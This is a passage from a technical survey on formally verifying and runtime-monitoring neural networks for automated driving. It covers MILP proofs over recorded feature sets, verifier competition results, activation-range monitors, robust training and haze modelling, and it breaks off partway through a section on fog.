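Suppose both features of the miniature have a recorded range of $[0,4]$ over the training images. The region is then a square that contains the corner $(4,0)$. At that corner the features sum to 4, so the characterizer outputs 1. The network's output is also 4, which is forbidden, so the proof fails.

But perhaps no training image came near that corner. Each feature may have ranged from 0 to 4 across the images while the difference $n_1 - n_2$ stayed within $[-1, 1]$. If the engineer also records this bound, the region shrinks from a square of area 16 to a diagonal band of area 7. The output is at most 1 everywhere in the band, so the property holds.

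Cheng and colleagues ran into the same problem on a real network. A minimum and maximum for each neuron commonly weren't enough, so in some cases they also recorded the smallest and largest difference between each neuron and the next one in the layer. A layer of 4,096 neurons has 4,095 such differences, compared with about 8.4 million if every pair were recorded. According to the published version of the paper, a single instruction in common software can compute all the adjacent differences, which makes it practical to check them in the car too. But the order of the neurons in a fully connected layer is arbitrary, so two neurons that rise and fall together may be far apart, and the adjacent differences may then capture little of the link between them.

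Drawing a separate box around each group of similar images, as Mangal and colleagues did for trucks, also tightens the region by leaving out the empty space between groups. Another way is to use convex polytopes, regions with flat faces at any angle, as Parameshwaran and Wang do. Their polytopes lie in the compressed space of their image generator, so the proof has to cover the generator and the whole driving network.

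A tighter region isn't always better, because the more the engineer records, the more the safety claim depends on the monitor. The miniature is an extreme case. Its output is the difference $n_1 - n_2$, so recording the range of that difference means noting that the output never reached 2 in training and assuming that it never will. The proof adds nothing to a simple check on the output while driving, and it doesn't use the characterizer. If the characterizer instead output 1 only when the sum exceeded 6, the square alone would be enough. Since $n_1$ is at most 4, $n_2$ would have to be above 2, so the output would stay below 2. This proof would use the road condition and assume only that each feature stays in its range. A real tail is less extreme because it has several layers between the features and the output, so the recorded differences are not the output itself.

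### Writing the search as a mixed-integer linear program

The search for a counterexample has to cover infinitely many feature values. Cheng and colleagues hand it to a solver as a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), a list of linear equations and inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. Weighted sums are already linear. The ReLU $a = \max(0, z)$ is not, but it consists of two linear pieces, and a variable $s$ that must be 0 or 1 can switch between them. If $z$ is known to lie between a negative number $m$ and a positive number $M$, these constraints describe the ReLU exactly:

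$$a \ge 0, \qquad a \ge z, \qquad a \le M s, \qquad a \le z - m(1 - s), \qquad s \in \{0, 1\}$$

With $s = 1$, the last inequality becomes $a \le z$. Combined with $a \ge z$, this gives $a = z$, and $a \ge 0$ then requires $z \ge 0$. With $s = 0$, the third inequality becomes $a \le 0$, so $a = 0$, and $a \ge z$ requires $z \le 0$. This is called the "big-M" encoding, after the constant that switches an inequality off. For the neuron $z = 2x_1 - 3x_2 + 1$ from the introduction, whose weighted sum lies in $[-0.8, 2.4]$, the two switched inequalities are $a \le 2.4s$ and $a \le z + 0.8(1 - s)$. A ReLU whose weighted sum can't take both signs needs no switch, because its mode is already fixed.

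The whole program has four groups of constraints:

1. The recorded feature set supplies a lower and an upper bound for each feature and, where the engineer recorded them, for each difference $n_{i+1} - n_i$.
2. The tail supplies an equation for each weighted sum and the big-M constraints for each undecided ReLU.
3. The characterizer supplies the same for its own layers, plus the requirement that its score be high enough for output 1.
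4. The risk condition $\psi$ supplies its inequalities on the output.

Values that satisfy all four groups are a counterexample. If the solver shows that no such values exist, the property holds over the recorded feature set. The miniature has no ReLU, so its program needs no switches:

$$0 \le n_1 \le 4, \qquad 0 \le n_2 \le 4, \qquad n_1 + n_2 \ge 3, \qquad n_1 - n_2 \ge 2$$

Solvers can't handle strict inequalities, so the encoding uses "at least 3" instead of "greater than 3". This enlarges the search space very slightly and keeps the method sound. The point $(4, 0)$ satisfies all the constraints. Adding $-1 \le n_1 - n_2 \le 1$ contradicts the last inequality, so the solver reports no solution.

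*nn-dependability-kit* (Cheng, Huang and Nührenberg, 2018) describes the open-source toolbox that the researchers adapted for the Audi study. Its verification function takes the network, bounds on the inputs, further linear constraints on the inputs, and the risk property. For a tail, the inputs are the cut-layer features. In the toolbox's own example, a network picks which of up to ten detected vehicles an adaptive cruise control should follow, and it must not pick an empty slot. That network's inputs are already meaningful quantities, so an engineer can write "slots 9 and 10 are empty" directly as a constraint, without a characterizer.

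### What the Audi study proved

The Audi network suited this method because its layers near the output were either ReLU or batch normalization. After training, batch normalization scales and shifts each neuron's value by fixed numbers, so it is linear. The MILP therefore described these layers exactly. The recorded feature set came from the A9 training images.

Cheng and colleagues proved that, if the features stay inside the recorded set, the network never suggests steering far left when the road bends right. They could not prove that it never suggests steering straight on such a road, and suspected that the main reason was an inherent limitation of the network. They called the evaluation preliminary and did not report the number of images, the size of the tail or the solving time, so the study shows that the method can work on an industrial network but not how much effort it takes.

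The proof may have failed because of a limitation of the network, but there are at least two other plausible explanations. The recorded region may contain combinations of features that no image produces, like the corner $(4, 0)$, and one of these may lead to the output "straight". The property may also be too strict. Bends range continuously from sharp to barely visible, and for the gentlest right bend, nearly straight is the correct output, so even a very good network would violate "never straight" close to the boundary of the road condition. "Never far left" is much easier to prove because it leaves a wide margin between correct and forbidden outputs, but it is also much less informative about whether the car stays on the road.

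An engineer could tell these explanations apart by finding the recorded images whose feature values are closest to the counterexample's. If one of those images shows a clear right bend and the network outputs "straight", the network is at fault. If the images show roads that people would hesitate to call bends, the property needs a stricter road condition, such as a minimum curvature. If no recorded image comes close, the region is probably too loose, and the engineer can record more differences or move the cut to an earlier layer. As future work, Cheng and colleagues propose a similar method that starts near the output and refines the analysis layer by layer.

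### Choosing a solver

Cheng and colleagues could use an exact method because the tail was small compared with the whole network. They chose MILP and name the specialised solvers Reluplex and Planet as suitable alternatives. All three can still take exponential time in the worst case, because verifying networks with piecewise-linear activations such as the ReLU is NP-complete, as *Learning to Split* (2025) explains.

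Linear relaxation avoids this growth by giving up exactness. If the switch $s$ may take any value between 0 and 1, the program becomes an ordinary linear program, which computers solve quickly. The big-M constraints then allow every $a$ between the ReLU itself and a straight line above it:

$$\max(0, z) \;\le\; a \;\le\; \frac{M(z - m)}{M - m}$$

For the neuron with range $[-0.8, 2.4]$, the line is $0.75(z + 0.8)$. At $z = 0$, the relaxed neuron can output up to 0.6, although the true value is 0. With loose bounds of −100 and 100, it could output up to 50. Tools therefore compute tight ranges for the neurons first, and the toolbox used in the Audi study does this with a fast range analysis before it runs the exact solver.

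In the introduction's example, the relaxation gives a tighter bound than interval arithmetic. Let $w = 2x_1 - 3x_2$, which lies in $[-1.8, 1.4]$, and let $y = a - b$ with $a = \text{ReLU}(w + 1)$ and $b = \text{ReLU}(w)$. The true maximum of $y$ is 1, but interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 2.4. The relaxation gives $a \le 0.75w + 1.35$, $b \ge 0$ and $b \ge w$, which together imply $y \le 1.35$. This proves that $y$ stays below 1.5, which interval arithmetic could not do.

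Modern bound propagation reaches similar bounds without a general-purpose solver. It bounds each ReLU with one line above and one below, then combines them through the layers. Graphics processors can do this very quickly. The lower line for $b$ can be $b \ge \alpha w$ with any slope $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. A slope of 0 gives $y \le 2.4$, a slope of 1 gives $y \le 1.8$, and a slope of 0.75 gives $y \le 1.35$. Leading tools search for the best slopes automatically.

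To prove that $y$ stays below 1.2, the relaxation isn't enough, and the tool has to split the problem into cases:

- If $w \ge 0$, both ReLUs pass their input through, so $y = (w + 1) - w = 1$.
- If $w \le 0$, then $b = 0$ and $a$ is at most 1, so $y$ is at most 1.

Both cases stay below 1.2, which completes the proof. This method is called branch and bound. The tool bounds the output over the whole region, stops if the bound is good enough, and otherwise splits on one ReLU and bounds each half the same way. It drops every case it has proved and keeps splitting the rest. Here one split was enough, even though two ReLUs have four possible combinations of modes. When thousands of ReLUs are undecided, the choice of which to split first matters a great deal. *Learning to Split* used reinforcement learning to train a policy for this choice. The policy solved more problems than the solver Marabou's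 built-in rules, with the clearest gains on the harder ones.

For a tail, it makes sense to try the fastest of these methods first. Bound propagation takes little time and may already prove a property with a wide margin, like "never far left". Branch and bound can settle most of the remaining properties. An exact MILP is still useful for small tails, and if the solver finishes, the engineer gets either a proof or a list of feature values to investigate.

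### What current tools can handle

The yearly verification competition best shows what these methods can now do. Eight teams took part in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) and eleven in 2026. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, combines bound propagation, optimised slopes and branch and bound on a graphics processor. For smaller networks it switches to a MILP with its own tight neuron ranges, so the encoding from the Audi study is still in use. Ladner and colleagues report that it solved 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track, or 94%. The minimal tool SuperSimple, which never splits a problem into cases, solved 46%.

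The winner's results vary widely with the kind of network:

| Networks | Size and main operations | Tasks | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence filters (safeNLP) | 128 ReLUs | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 300 ReLUs | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Image classifier VGGNet16 | 138 million parameters; convolution, ReLU, max pooling | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
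| Image classifiers for CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million parameters; convolution, ReLU, shortcut connections | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Simplified YOLO object detector | convolution, ReLU, shortcut connections | 72 | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 parameters; attention | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million parameters; values restricted to ±1 | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

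The smallest networks in the table are the closest match to a driving tail. In safeNLP, a large language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a small network classifies the list. The verifier checks only the small network, starting from a box around the recorded lists for one sentence and its rewordings, much as Cheng and colleagues start from recorded features. Two tools solved every task, each within 20 seconds. But 61% of the boxes contained a counterexample, and those values may not come from any real sentence. As in the Audi study, interpreting a counterexample can be harder than finding it.

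The large image classifiers are a less reliable guide to feasibility because most of their tasks allow only small changes to one image, such as a shift of 1/255 in each pixel for the vision transformers. A feature set recorded for all right bends is far broader. Wide, fully connected tails may be more like the competition's CORA benchmark, whose networks have seven layers of 250 ReLUs. Under deliberately short time limits, α,β-CROWN proved 25 of the benchmark's 180 properties, found counterexamples to 127 and left 28 open. Verifying a tail with a few hundred ReLUs therefore looks feasible today, but for DeepDriving's layers of 4,096 neurons, feasibility would depend heavily on how tight the recorded set is.

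The types of layer in a network can matter as much as its size. In *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation*, Bukhari, Flinkow and colleagues (2024) tried to verify a small network, with 234,136 parameters, that finds the centre of a Lego track in a robot car's camera image. Two verifiers rejected the network because of unsupported operations, which the team attributed to max pooling and the tanh function at the output. Another returned a generic error, and a fourth gave an inconclusive answer. α,β-CROWN, built mainly for classifiers, needed modification to handle a network that outputs coordinates. NNV returned bounds, but they were too wide to be of much use. When each normalised pixel could change by just 0.001, they placed the track centre between columns 9 and 107 of an image 112 pixels wide.

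A tail-only proof would have avoided much of this. If Bukhari and colleagues had cut the network after its second pooling layer, the tail would have had no max pooling and 384 ReLUs instead of about 16,000. The tanh need not be an obstacle either. It always increases with its input, so a limit on a single output corresponds to a limit on the tanh's input, which the engineer can put into $\psi$ instead. Bukhari and colleagues would still have needed a characterizer and a recorded feature set, and with only 385 images, that set might have missed much of what the camera can see.

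Attention, the central operation of transformers, still takes a lot of computation to verify. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) tested its effect on an emergency-braking system that estimates distance from camera images. The method verified 120 regions of the system's states with a convolutional perception network and 55 with an attention network of similar size. With a larger attention network of 1.73 million parameters, it verified only 10 using the same amount of computation, though that network estimated distance more than twice as accurately. In the 2026 competition, a tool called ACT reported proving all 200 vision-transformer properties, compared with 123 for the winner. But ACT gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks, and the designers of the vision-transformer benchmark warn that it may not expose unsound tools, because they removed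 the images for which they could find counterexamples. An engineer can avoid verifying attention by starting the proof after the last attention layer, provided the features there still carry information about the road condition.

The standard file format for verification tasks used to be another obstacle. Ladner and colleagues note that its first version could not express linear constraints between variables or properties that involve several networks. Verifying a tail with a characterizer and recorded differences requires both. Engineers could work around this by merging the tail and characterizer into one network and adding the differences as extra outputs. Version 2.0, released in 2026, supports such properties directly, but tools do not yet fully support the new version and fall back on the old format for constructs they don't recognize.

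Verification tools can also be wrong. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 incorrect or unsupported answers in the main track, and even α,β-CROWN gave one, on a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples. For a safety argument, it is therefore sensible to run a second tool with independent code. This has become easier, as two researchers built Vibecheck, which came second and gave no incorrect answers, in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code. Agreement between tools is still weaker evidence than a proof that anyone can check, and the organisers eventually want to require such a proof from every tool that declares a property proved.

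## Monitoring the proof's assumption while driving

The Audi proof holds only while the cut-layer values stay inside the recorded feature set, so the car needs a runtime monitor that checks them on every camera frame. The network already computes these values, so the monitor only has to compare them with the stored set. Cheng and colleagues recommend this check even for networks without a proof, since an unusually high or low value in a late layer can be a sign of a gap in the training data or of a car that has left its ODD.

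### After a warning

A warning doesn't supply a better output, so the rest of the system has to respond. In *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns*, Cheng (2020) suggests reducing the system's functions or driving more cautiously. For example, the car might hand control to a classical system, or slow down and keep a larger gap.

Either response takes time. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) describes a perception system that processes 10 images a second and misses an object. The car keeps moving towards the object until the monitor detects the error, and if that takes too long, even full braking can't prevent a collision. At 108 km/h, a car travels 3 metres between images. Engineers could suppress isolated false alarms by waiting for five warnings in a row, but the car would then react 12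 metres later than if it responded to the first.

Warnings also help engineers. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, treat frequent warnings as a sign that images from the road have drifted from the training data and that the network may need an update. If the car logs the frames that trigger warnings, engineers can retrain the network on those frames and add them to the set over which they prove the property.

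### Minimum and maximum per neuron

The simplest monitor stores one range for each neuron in the monitored layer:

1. Start with an empty range for every neuron.
2. Run a training image through the network up to the monitored layer.
3. Widen each neuron's range just enough to include its new value.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for all training images, then freeze the ranges.
5. While driving, warn if any neuron's value lies outside its range.

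By construction, no training image triggers a warning. The check also takes little computation. A layer of 4,096 neurons needs 8,192 comparisons per frame, while connecting two such layers takes about 16.8 million multiplications. If the proof also relied on the differences between adjacent neurons, the monitor has to check those ranges too.

The empty space inside the box weakens the monitor as well as the proof. In the earlier two-feature example, a new image with feature values at the corner $(4, 0)$ triggers no warning, although no training image came near that corner. If engineers use a separate box for each group of similar images, the proof has to succeed for every box.

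### On-off patterns in a binary decision diagram

The monitor in the 2018 study ignores the size of each value and records only whether the neuron is active:

1. Run a training image through the network. Write 1 for each neuron whose value is above a threshold, usually zero, and 0 for each of the others.
2. Add this pattern of bits to the stored set, and repeat for the other training images.
3. Optionally, enlarge the set with every pattern that differs from a stored one in at most $\gamma$ bits.
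4. While driving, compute the pattern for each frame and warn if the set doesn't contain it.

The set of patterns can become enormous, so the researchers store it as a binary decision diagram, a branching chart in which each node tests one bit and each path ends in "stored" or "not stored". Patterns share branches, and a path skips any bit that makes no difference. A lookup takes at most one step per bit, however many patterns the set contains. In practice the diagrams can handle only about 200 bits, so for wider layers the researchers monitor only the neurons that most affect the output.

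On-off patterns can reveal combinations that ranges miss, such as two neurons that are each often active but never at the same time. But the values 0.6 and 60 give the same bit, so an on-off monitor alone can't confirm that neuron values stay within the ranges assumed in a proof.

The choice of $\gamma$ matters a great deal. Cheng and colleagues tested their monitor on a network that reads handwritten digits and misclassifies 1.19% of validation images. Because this network sorts images into classes, they stored a separate set for each digit and used only correctly classified training images. The last column below follows from their figures:

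| Bits that may differ ($\gamma$) | Images with a warning | Warnings where the network was wrong | Share of all errors with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% | 69% |
| 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% | 37% |
| 2 | 0.60% | 31.66% | 16% |

A larger $\gamma$ makes each warning more credible, but the monitor also misses more errors. At $\gamma = 2$, it misses about five out of six.

### Bounding each training image before storing it

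When Cheng moved from standard image collections to a real race track, small changes such as the light at different times of day caused too many false alarms. Enlarging the stored region with extra validation images didn't solve the problem. The robust monitor instead stores everything that a slightly altered training image could produce:

1. Choose the layer at which the disturbance enters (layer 0 means the pixels) and its maximum size $\Delta$.
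2. For each training image, let every value in that layer vary by up to $\Delta$ in either direction.
3. Use bound propagation to compute a lower bound $l_j$ and an upper bound $u_j$ for each neuron $j$ in the monitored layer.
4. For a range monitor, widen the stored range of each neuron to include both bounds. For an on-off monitor, store 1 if $l_j$ is above the threshold, 0 if $u_j$ is at or below it, and "don't care" if the threshold lies between them.

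While driving, the check is the same as before, because the disturbance enters only when engineers build the monitor.

Suppose a training image gives four neurons the values below, before the ReLU, and the threshold is zero:

| Neuron | Value | Bounds under disturbance | Ordinary bit | Robust bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | $[0.5, 1.1]$ | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.1 | $[-0.2, 0.4]$ | 1 | – |
| 3 | −0.05 | $[-0.3, 0.2]$ | 0 | – |
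| 4 | −0.6 | $[-0.9, -0.3]$ | 0 | 0 |

The ordinary monitor stores the single pattern 1100. The robust one stores $(1, -, -, 0)$, which stands for 1000, 1010, 1100 and 1110. Suppose slightly dimmer light changes the second value to −0.1 and the third to 0.1. The new pattern, 1010, triggers a warning from the ordinary monitor but not from the robust one. The four patterns take no extra space in the decision diagram, which only tests that the first bit is 1 and the last is 0.

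Since bound propagation tends to overestimate, a large $\Delta$ or a long path from the pixels to the monitored layer can turn most bits into "don't care". The monitor then accepts almost any input. Applying the disturbance at a later layer keeps the bounds tighter.

Cheng also describes a version that uses two bits per neuron to record which of four intervals the neuron's value falls in. With suitable thresholds, this version can check both ranges and combinations.

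### The race-track test

Cheng tested the monitors on a laboratory race track, with a network that outputs waypoints from camera images. The best ordinary monitor raised false alarms, warning when the car was inside its ODD, on 0.62% of images. It warned at a substantially higher rate in darkness, at a construction site and with ice on the track, all of which were missing from the training data. The robust monitor cut false alarms by 80%, to 0.125%, while detection stayed roughly the same. Cheng calls the evaluation preliminary and gives no detection rates, so it isn't clear how many of the dark or icy images either monitor caught.

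At 30 frames a second, a false-alarm rate of 0.62% means about 11 false alarms a minute, and a rate of 0.125% means about 2. Neighbouring frames look alike, so the alarms probably come in bursts, and there would be fewer separate interruptions. Still, 0.125% means 135 false alarms an hour, far too many if the car slows down or gives up control each time. Reducing them to one an hour would require a rate below 0.001% of frames.

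The false-alarm rate alone is a poor measure of a monitor's quality. Cheng found that some monitors with no false alarms were of little use because they hardly ever warned. A monitor that accepts every possible value would never raise a false alarm, so engineers also need to measure how often a monitor warns in situations they deliberately kept out of the training data.

### What a warning and silence mean

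Cheng proves a guarantee for the robust monitor. Suppose the disturbance enters at layer $k$. If an image $in$ triggers a warning, then no training image $in_{tr}$ satisfies

$$|f_j^{(k)}(in) - f_j^{(k)}(in_{tr})| \le \Delta \quad \text{for every neuron } j \text{ in layer } k.$$

A warning therefore means that no training example was close in this sense. The output may still be right, because networks often handle unfamiliar images correctly.

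When $k = 0$, the lemma rules out false alarms only for near-copies of training images, because nearly every new photograph differs from every training photograph by more than a small $\Delta$ in at least one pixel. The lower false-alarm rate on the race track is better evidence that the method helps with ordinary changes in lighting.

Even when the monitor raises no alarm, the current image may be unlike any training image, because the stored region includes areas with no training data. The network's output may also be wrong. Checking the output directly would require the correct answer, which is not available while the car drives, as Cheng and colleagues point out in their 2023 tutorial.

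When the monitor raises no alarm, the proof guarantees that the network's output can't satisfy the risk condition on any bend the characterizer recognises. But the monitor can also raise no alarm on a bend the characterizer misses, and the proof doesn't cover that case.

### The proof must cover everything the monitor accepts

A robust monitor accepts a larger region than the recorded feature set. If someone adds it to a finished proof that covers only the recorded set, some frames lie outside the proof without triggering a warning.

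In the version of the two-feature example where the characterizer outputs 1 only when $n_1 + n_2 > 6$, the proof that the network's output, $n_1 - n_2$, stays below 2 succeeded with both features in $[0, 4]$. If a robust monitor widens both ranges to $[-0.1, 4.1]$, it gives no warning at the point $(4.1, 1.95)$. The features there sum to 6.05, so the characterizer outputs 1, but the network's output is 2.15, which is forbidden.

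Cheng writes that the robust method fits easily into earlier work, including the Audi verification. This is true only if engineers rerun the proof over the wider region, and the new proof may fail. They would then have to reduce $\Delta$ and accept more false alarms, or find a tighter description of the region. The 2023 tutorial handles this correctly by adding a small buffer to both ends of every recorded range and using the same widened ranges in the monitor and the proof.

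Other ways of making a monitor more tolerant have the same effect. Allowing patterns to differ in $\gamma$ bits enlarges the accepted region, and leaving a neuron unmonitored removes any limit on its value. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) replaces the yes-or-no decision with a score that counts how many values lie outside the nearest box. If the monitor tolerated a score of 2, any two neurons could take arbitrarily large values without a warning, and few proofs would still hold. A sensible use of such a score is to treat the proof as void as soon as one value is out of range, and to reserve the strongest responses, such as stopping, for high scores.

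### How well monitors recognise unfamiliar driving images

A range monitor checks the proof's assumption exactly, because it detects every frame whose values leave the region. Recent evidence is mixed on whether unfamiliar road scenes push the values out of the region, and most of it comes from related monitors, not from the min-max box itself.

*Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (Keser, Orhan and colleagues, 2025) compared monitors on street images and scored them by AUROC, the probability that a monitor rates a random unfamiliar image as more unusual than a random familiar one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The first two monitors below used a perception network trained on the Cityscapes street images. The third used Grounding DINO, a large model trained on much more varied images, and estimated how common an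 image's features were among the Cityscapes images.

| Monitor | Real obstacles on the road | Artificially inserted objects | Artificial fog | Artificial rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to nearest training images, in the network's own features | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| GradNorm, based on the network's gradients | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Density of Grounding DINO features | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

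The distance monitor is the most similar to a box, since both depend on how far the features lie from those of the training images. It did little better than guessing in fog and worse in rain. Even the Grounding DINO monitor had trouble with real rain. With a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, it also accepted 35% of rainy ones, compared with 4% of snowy ones. At 30 frames a second, that threshold would also cause about 90 false alarms a minute on familiar images.

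*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) tests a box monitor, though on a network that detects runways for landing aircraft. The network made errors on 20.2% of ordinary test images. The box caught about a fifth of these errors and also rejected correct results on 6.6% of all images. Under the strongest noise, the network failed on 81.6% of images, and the box caught only about 6% of the failures. It caught 21% of the failures under the strongest defocus blur and 34% under the strongest brightness change. Some of this weakness may be specific to detection, since the box checks only runways that the network has found, whereas a waypoint network always produces an output to check.

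A much simpler monitor, which checks each image's brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges, rejected every image with the strongest noise, including the 18.4% that the network handled correctly. Combining both monitors with a check on the aircraft's position and attitude caught about half the errors on ordinary images, but also rejected correct results on 31% of all images.

Other studies test whether unusual features predict a wrong output. Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, examined VAD, an end-to-end planner that outputs six waypoints. They counted a planned path as a failure if it deviated from a human driver's by more than 2 metres on average or introduced a collision. Unusual camera features predicted these failures no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.500, and unusual features in the planner's bird's-eye view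 reached 0.526. Unusual features were more informative for LaneSegNet, a network that maps lanes, with AUROCs of 0.636 to 0.729.

Training a monitor on labelled failures helped much more. Such a monitor scored 0.844 using VAD's internal planning features. Another scored 0.900 using only the car's own motion, the driving command and the planned path, and adding the internal features brought no measurable gain. The output may therefore be more useful than the late layers for predicting failures. But an output monitor can't replace the range check, because it can't detect when the cut-layer values have left the region assumed in the proof.

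Giving a monitor several successive frames instead of one helps only a little. Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, trained a monitor to recognise when a laser-scan object detector misses a road user ahead. Using a short sequence raised the AUROC from 0.686 to 0.704. To catch 95% of the frames with a missed object, the monitor still had to raise false alarms on 75.9% of the other frames.

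When an unfamiliar scene triggers no warning, the main danger for a verified direct-perception network is that its characterizer may fail. If fog leaves the cut-layer values inside the region, the proof still applies, but only when the characterizer recognises the bend, and it may not have been tested in fog. It therefore makes sense to run a separate image monitor, such as the one based on Grounding DINO, alongside the range check. The range check tests the proof's assumption about the features, while the image monitor can flag many of the conditions in which the characterizer is unproven.

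## Bounding the effect of noise, fog and darkness on the output

A monitor's warning doesn't show how far off the output is, but engineers can calculate in advance how far known disturbances, such as sensor noise, fog or darkness, could shift it. They take an image with a known output, define the set of all images the disturbance could produce from it, and compute how much the output can change across that set.

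### Robustness for a numerical output

A classifier is robust if small changes to an image don't change the predicted class. An affordance is a number that nearly always shifts a little when the image does, so a definition of robustness has to say how much shift is acceptable. *Towards Robust Direct Perception Networks for Automated Driving* (Cheng, 2019) sets a tolerance $\Delta$ and counts a prediction as correct if it lies within $\Delta$ of the label. (In the robust monitor, $\Delta$ was the size of the disturbance, which is written $\kappa$ here.) The tolerance can come from a contract between a carmaker and its supplier, or from uncertainty in the labels. In a rough trial, two attempts to mark the lane centre on the same image, 1,280 pixels wide, commonly differed by 10 pixels, and there is little point in training a network to be more precise than its labels.

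For a label $lb$ and an output $y$, the error is the distance from $y$ to the tolerance interval:

$$e(y) = \max\big(0,\; (lb - \Delta) - y,\; y - (lb + \Delta)\big)$$

The tolerance loss squares this error, sums it over the network's outputs and averages it over the training images. With $\Delta = 0$ it is the ordinary mean squared error. If the label is 1.5 and $\Delta$ is 2.5, the tolerance interval is $[-1, 4]$. Outputs of 0 and 3.9 both have zero error, and an output of 5.5 has an error of 1.5. Training therefore focuses on predictions that fall outside their tolerance intervals.

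### Training on the computed range

Engineers can also train the network to give a good output when its features are disturbed. As in the robust monitor, they let every value in a chosen layer vary by up to $\kappa$ around a training image's values. Here they propagate the bounds all the way to the output, which gives a range $[L, U]$, and the loss penalises any part of that range outside the tolerance interval.

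The penalty for each part is the distance from its midpoint to the nearest end of the tolerance interval. Suppose the output range is $[-2, 5.5]$ and the tolerance is again $[-1, 4]$. The midpoint of $[-2, -1]$ is $-1.5$, which is 0.5 outside the tolerance, and the midpoint of $[4, 5.5]$ is 4.75, which is 0.75 outside. The loss for this output is $0.5 + 0.75 = 1.25$, which training then squares like any other error. Cheng proves that averaging the errors of the two endpoints always gives the same number, here $(1 + 1.5)/2 = 1.25$, so the loss takes little computation on a graphics processor.

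Engineers can introduce the requirements gradually by training first with the ordinary squared error, then adding the tolerance, and finally raising $\kappa$ from zero. Starting at a late layer keeps the bounds tight, as in the tail proof. Cheng also expects a shift in late features to represent whole-image changes, such as distortion, better than independent pixel noise does.

### What zero loss guarantees

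If the loss for a training image is zero, its whole output range lies inside the tolerance interval. Any other image, whether or not it appears in a dataset, then produces an output within $\Delta$ of the training image's label if its features at the chosen layer are all within $\kappa$ of the training image's features.

Cheng states this result for zero loss over the entire training set, but adds that in practice the loss never approaches zero. But the argument applies to each image separately, so engineers can count the training images with zero loss and claim the guarantee for those.

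The guarantee's coverage of a foggy image depends on how much the fog changes the features. An engineer could measure this by running clear and foggy images of the same scene through the network and comparing their features. With $\kappa = 0.01$, a change of 0.02 in a single feature puts the foggy image outside the guarantee.

Another, less obvious gap is that the guarantee ties the new output to the training image's label, which may be wrong for the new image. If the early layers map an image of a right bend to features within $\kappa$ of those of a straight road in the training set, the output is provably close to "straight".

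### The lane-centre experiment

Cheng tested the method on TuSimple, a public collection of motorway images with labelled lane markings. The network took greyscale images of 320 by 128 pixels and predicted the horizontal position of the lane centre at a fixed height in the image. The label was the midpoint between the markings on either side of the car. Cheng trained 20 networks from different random starting weights, then trained the best six for ten more rounds with the robust loss, using $\Delta = 10$ and $\kappa = 0.01$ at a fully connected layer.

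Cheng tested the models with the fast gradient sign method, an attack that changes every pixel by the same small amount $\epsilon$ in whichever direction most increases the error. For images that the network had got exactly right, Cheng looked for the smallest $\epsilon$ that moved the prediction by 80 pixels. In models 1 and 6, robust training raised this minimum $\epsilon$ for a large share of the images. Some other models, such as model 2, did not improve significantly. Average accuracy stayed about the same.

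This evidence is modest, partly because the attack takes a single step and is weaker than attacks that take many. An 80-pixel error is also far beyond the 10-pixel tolerance, so the test did not measure the property the loss is meant to secure. The robust versions had ten more rounds of training than the networks they were compared with, which could explain part of the gain. Cheng calls for tests on more datasets and a better understanding of how to choose $\Delta$, $\kappa$ and the layer.

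Still, there is a good reason to put the computed range into the loss, as Cheng does, because a lower loss generally means tighter bounds. Training a network to resist attacks doesn't necessarily make it easier to verify. Bukhari and colleagues also trained their track-centre network to be robust, but they did it by searching for the worst noise on each image and penalising violations there. The network then satisfied the requirement much more often in tests, but its provable bounds did not improve. With noise of 0.001 per pixel, the horizontal range for the track centre was one column wider than the ordinary network's, and with noise of 0.01, both ranges covered the whole image.

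### Fog as a line between two images

Letting each pixel vary independently within a range is a poor way to model bad weather or darkness. Night changes many pixels by a large amount, and ranges wide enough to include the night image also allow countless images that no camera could record. Researchers have therefore looked for narrower sets of images.

Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*, modelled haze by mixing every pixel with one fog colour $C$:

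$$x' = (1 - \epsilon)\,x + \epsilon\, C$$

The verifier then has only one unknown, the haze level $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1. For two small classifiers of speed-limit signs, the researchers computed how much haze each of 30 images could take before the predicted class changed. The formal results matched those from ordinary testing on all 30. A network's tolerance of pixel noise was a poor guide to its tolerance of haze. On one sign, the first network withstood less noise than the second (0.002 against 0.006) but more haze (0.623 against 0.525). In the same year, *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) took the straight line from a clear image of a digit to a fogged copy and changed a network's weights so that every image on the line got the right class.

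Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, brought this idea to driving. In the simulator CARLA, they rendered a clear image and a degraded one from exactly the same camera position $p$, and let the verifier consider every blend of the two:

$$x_p(s) = x_p^{\text{clear}} + s\,\big(x_p^{\text{cond}} - x_p^{\text{clear}}\big), \qquad s \in [0, 1]$$

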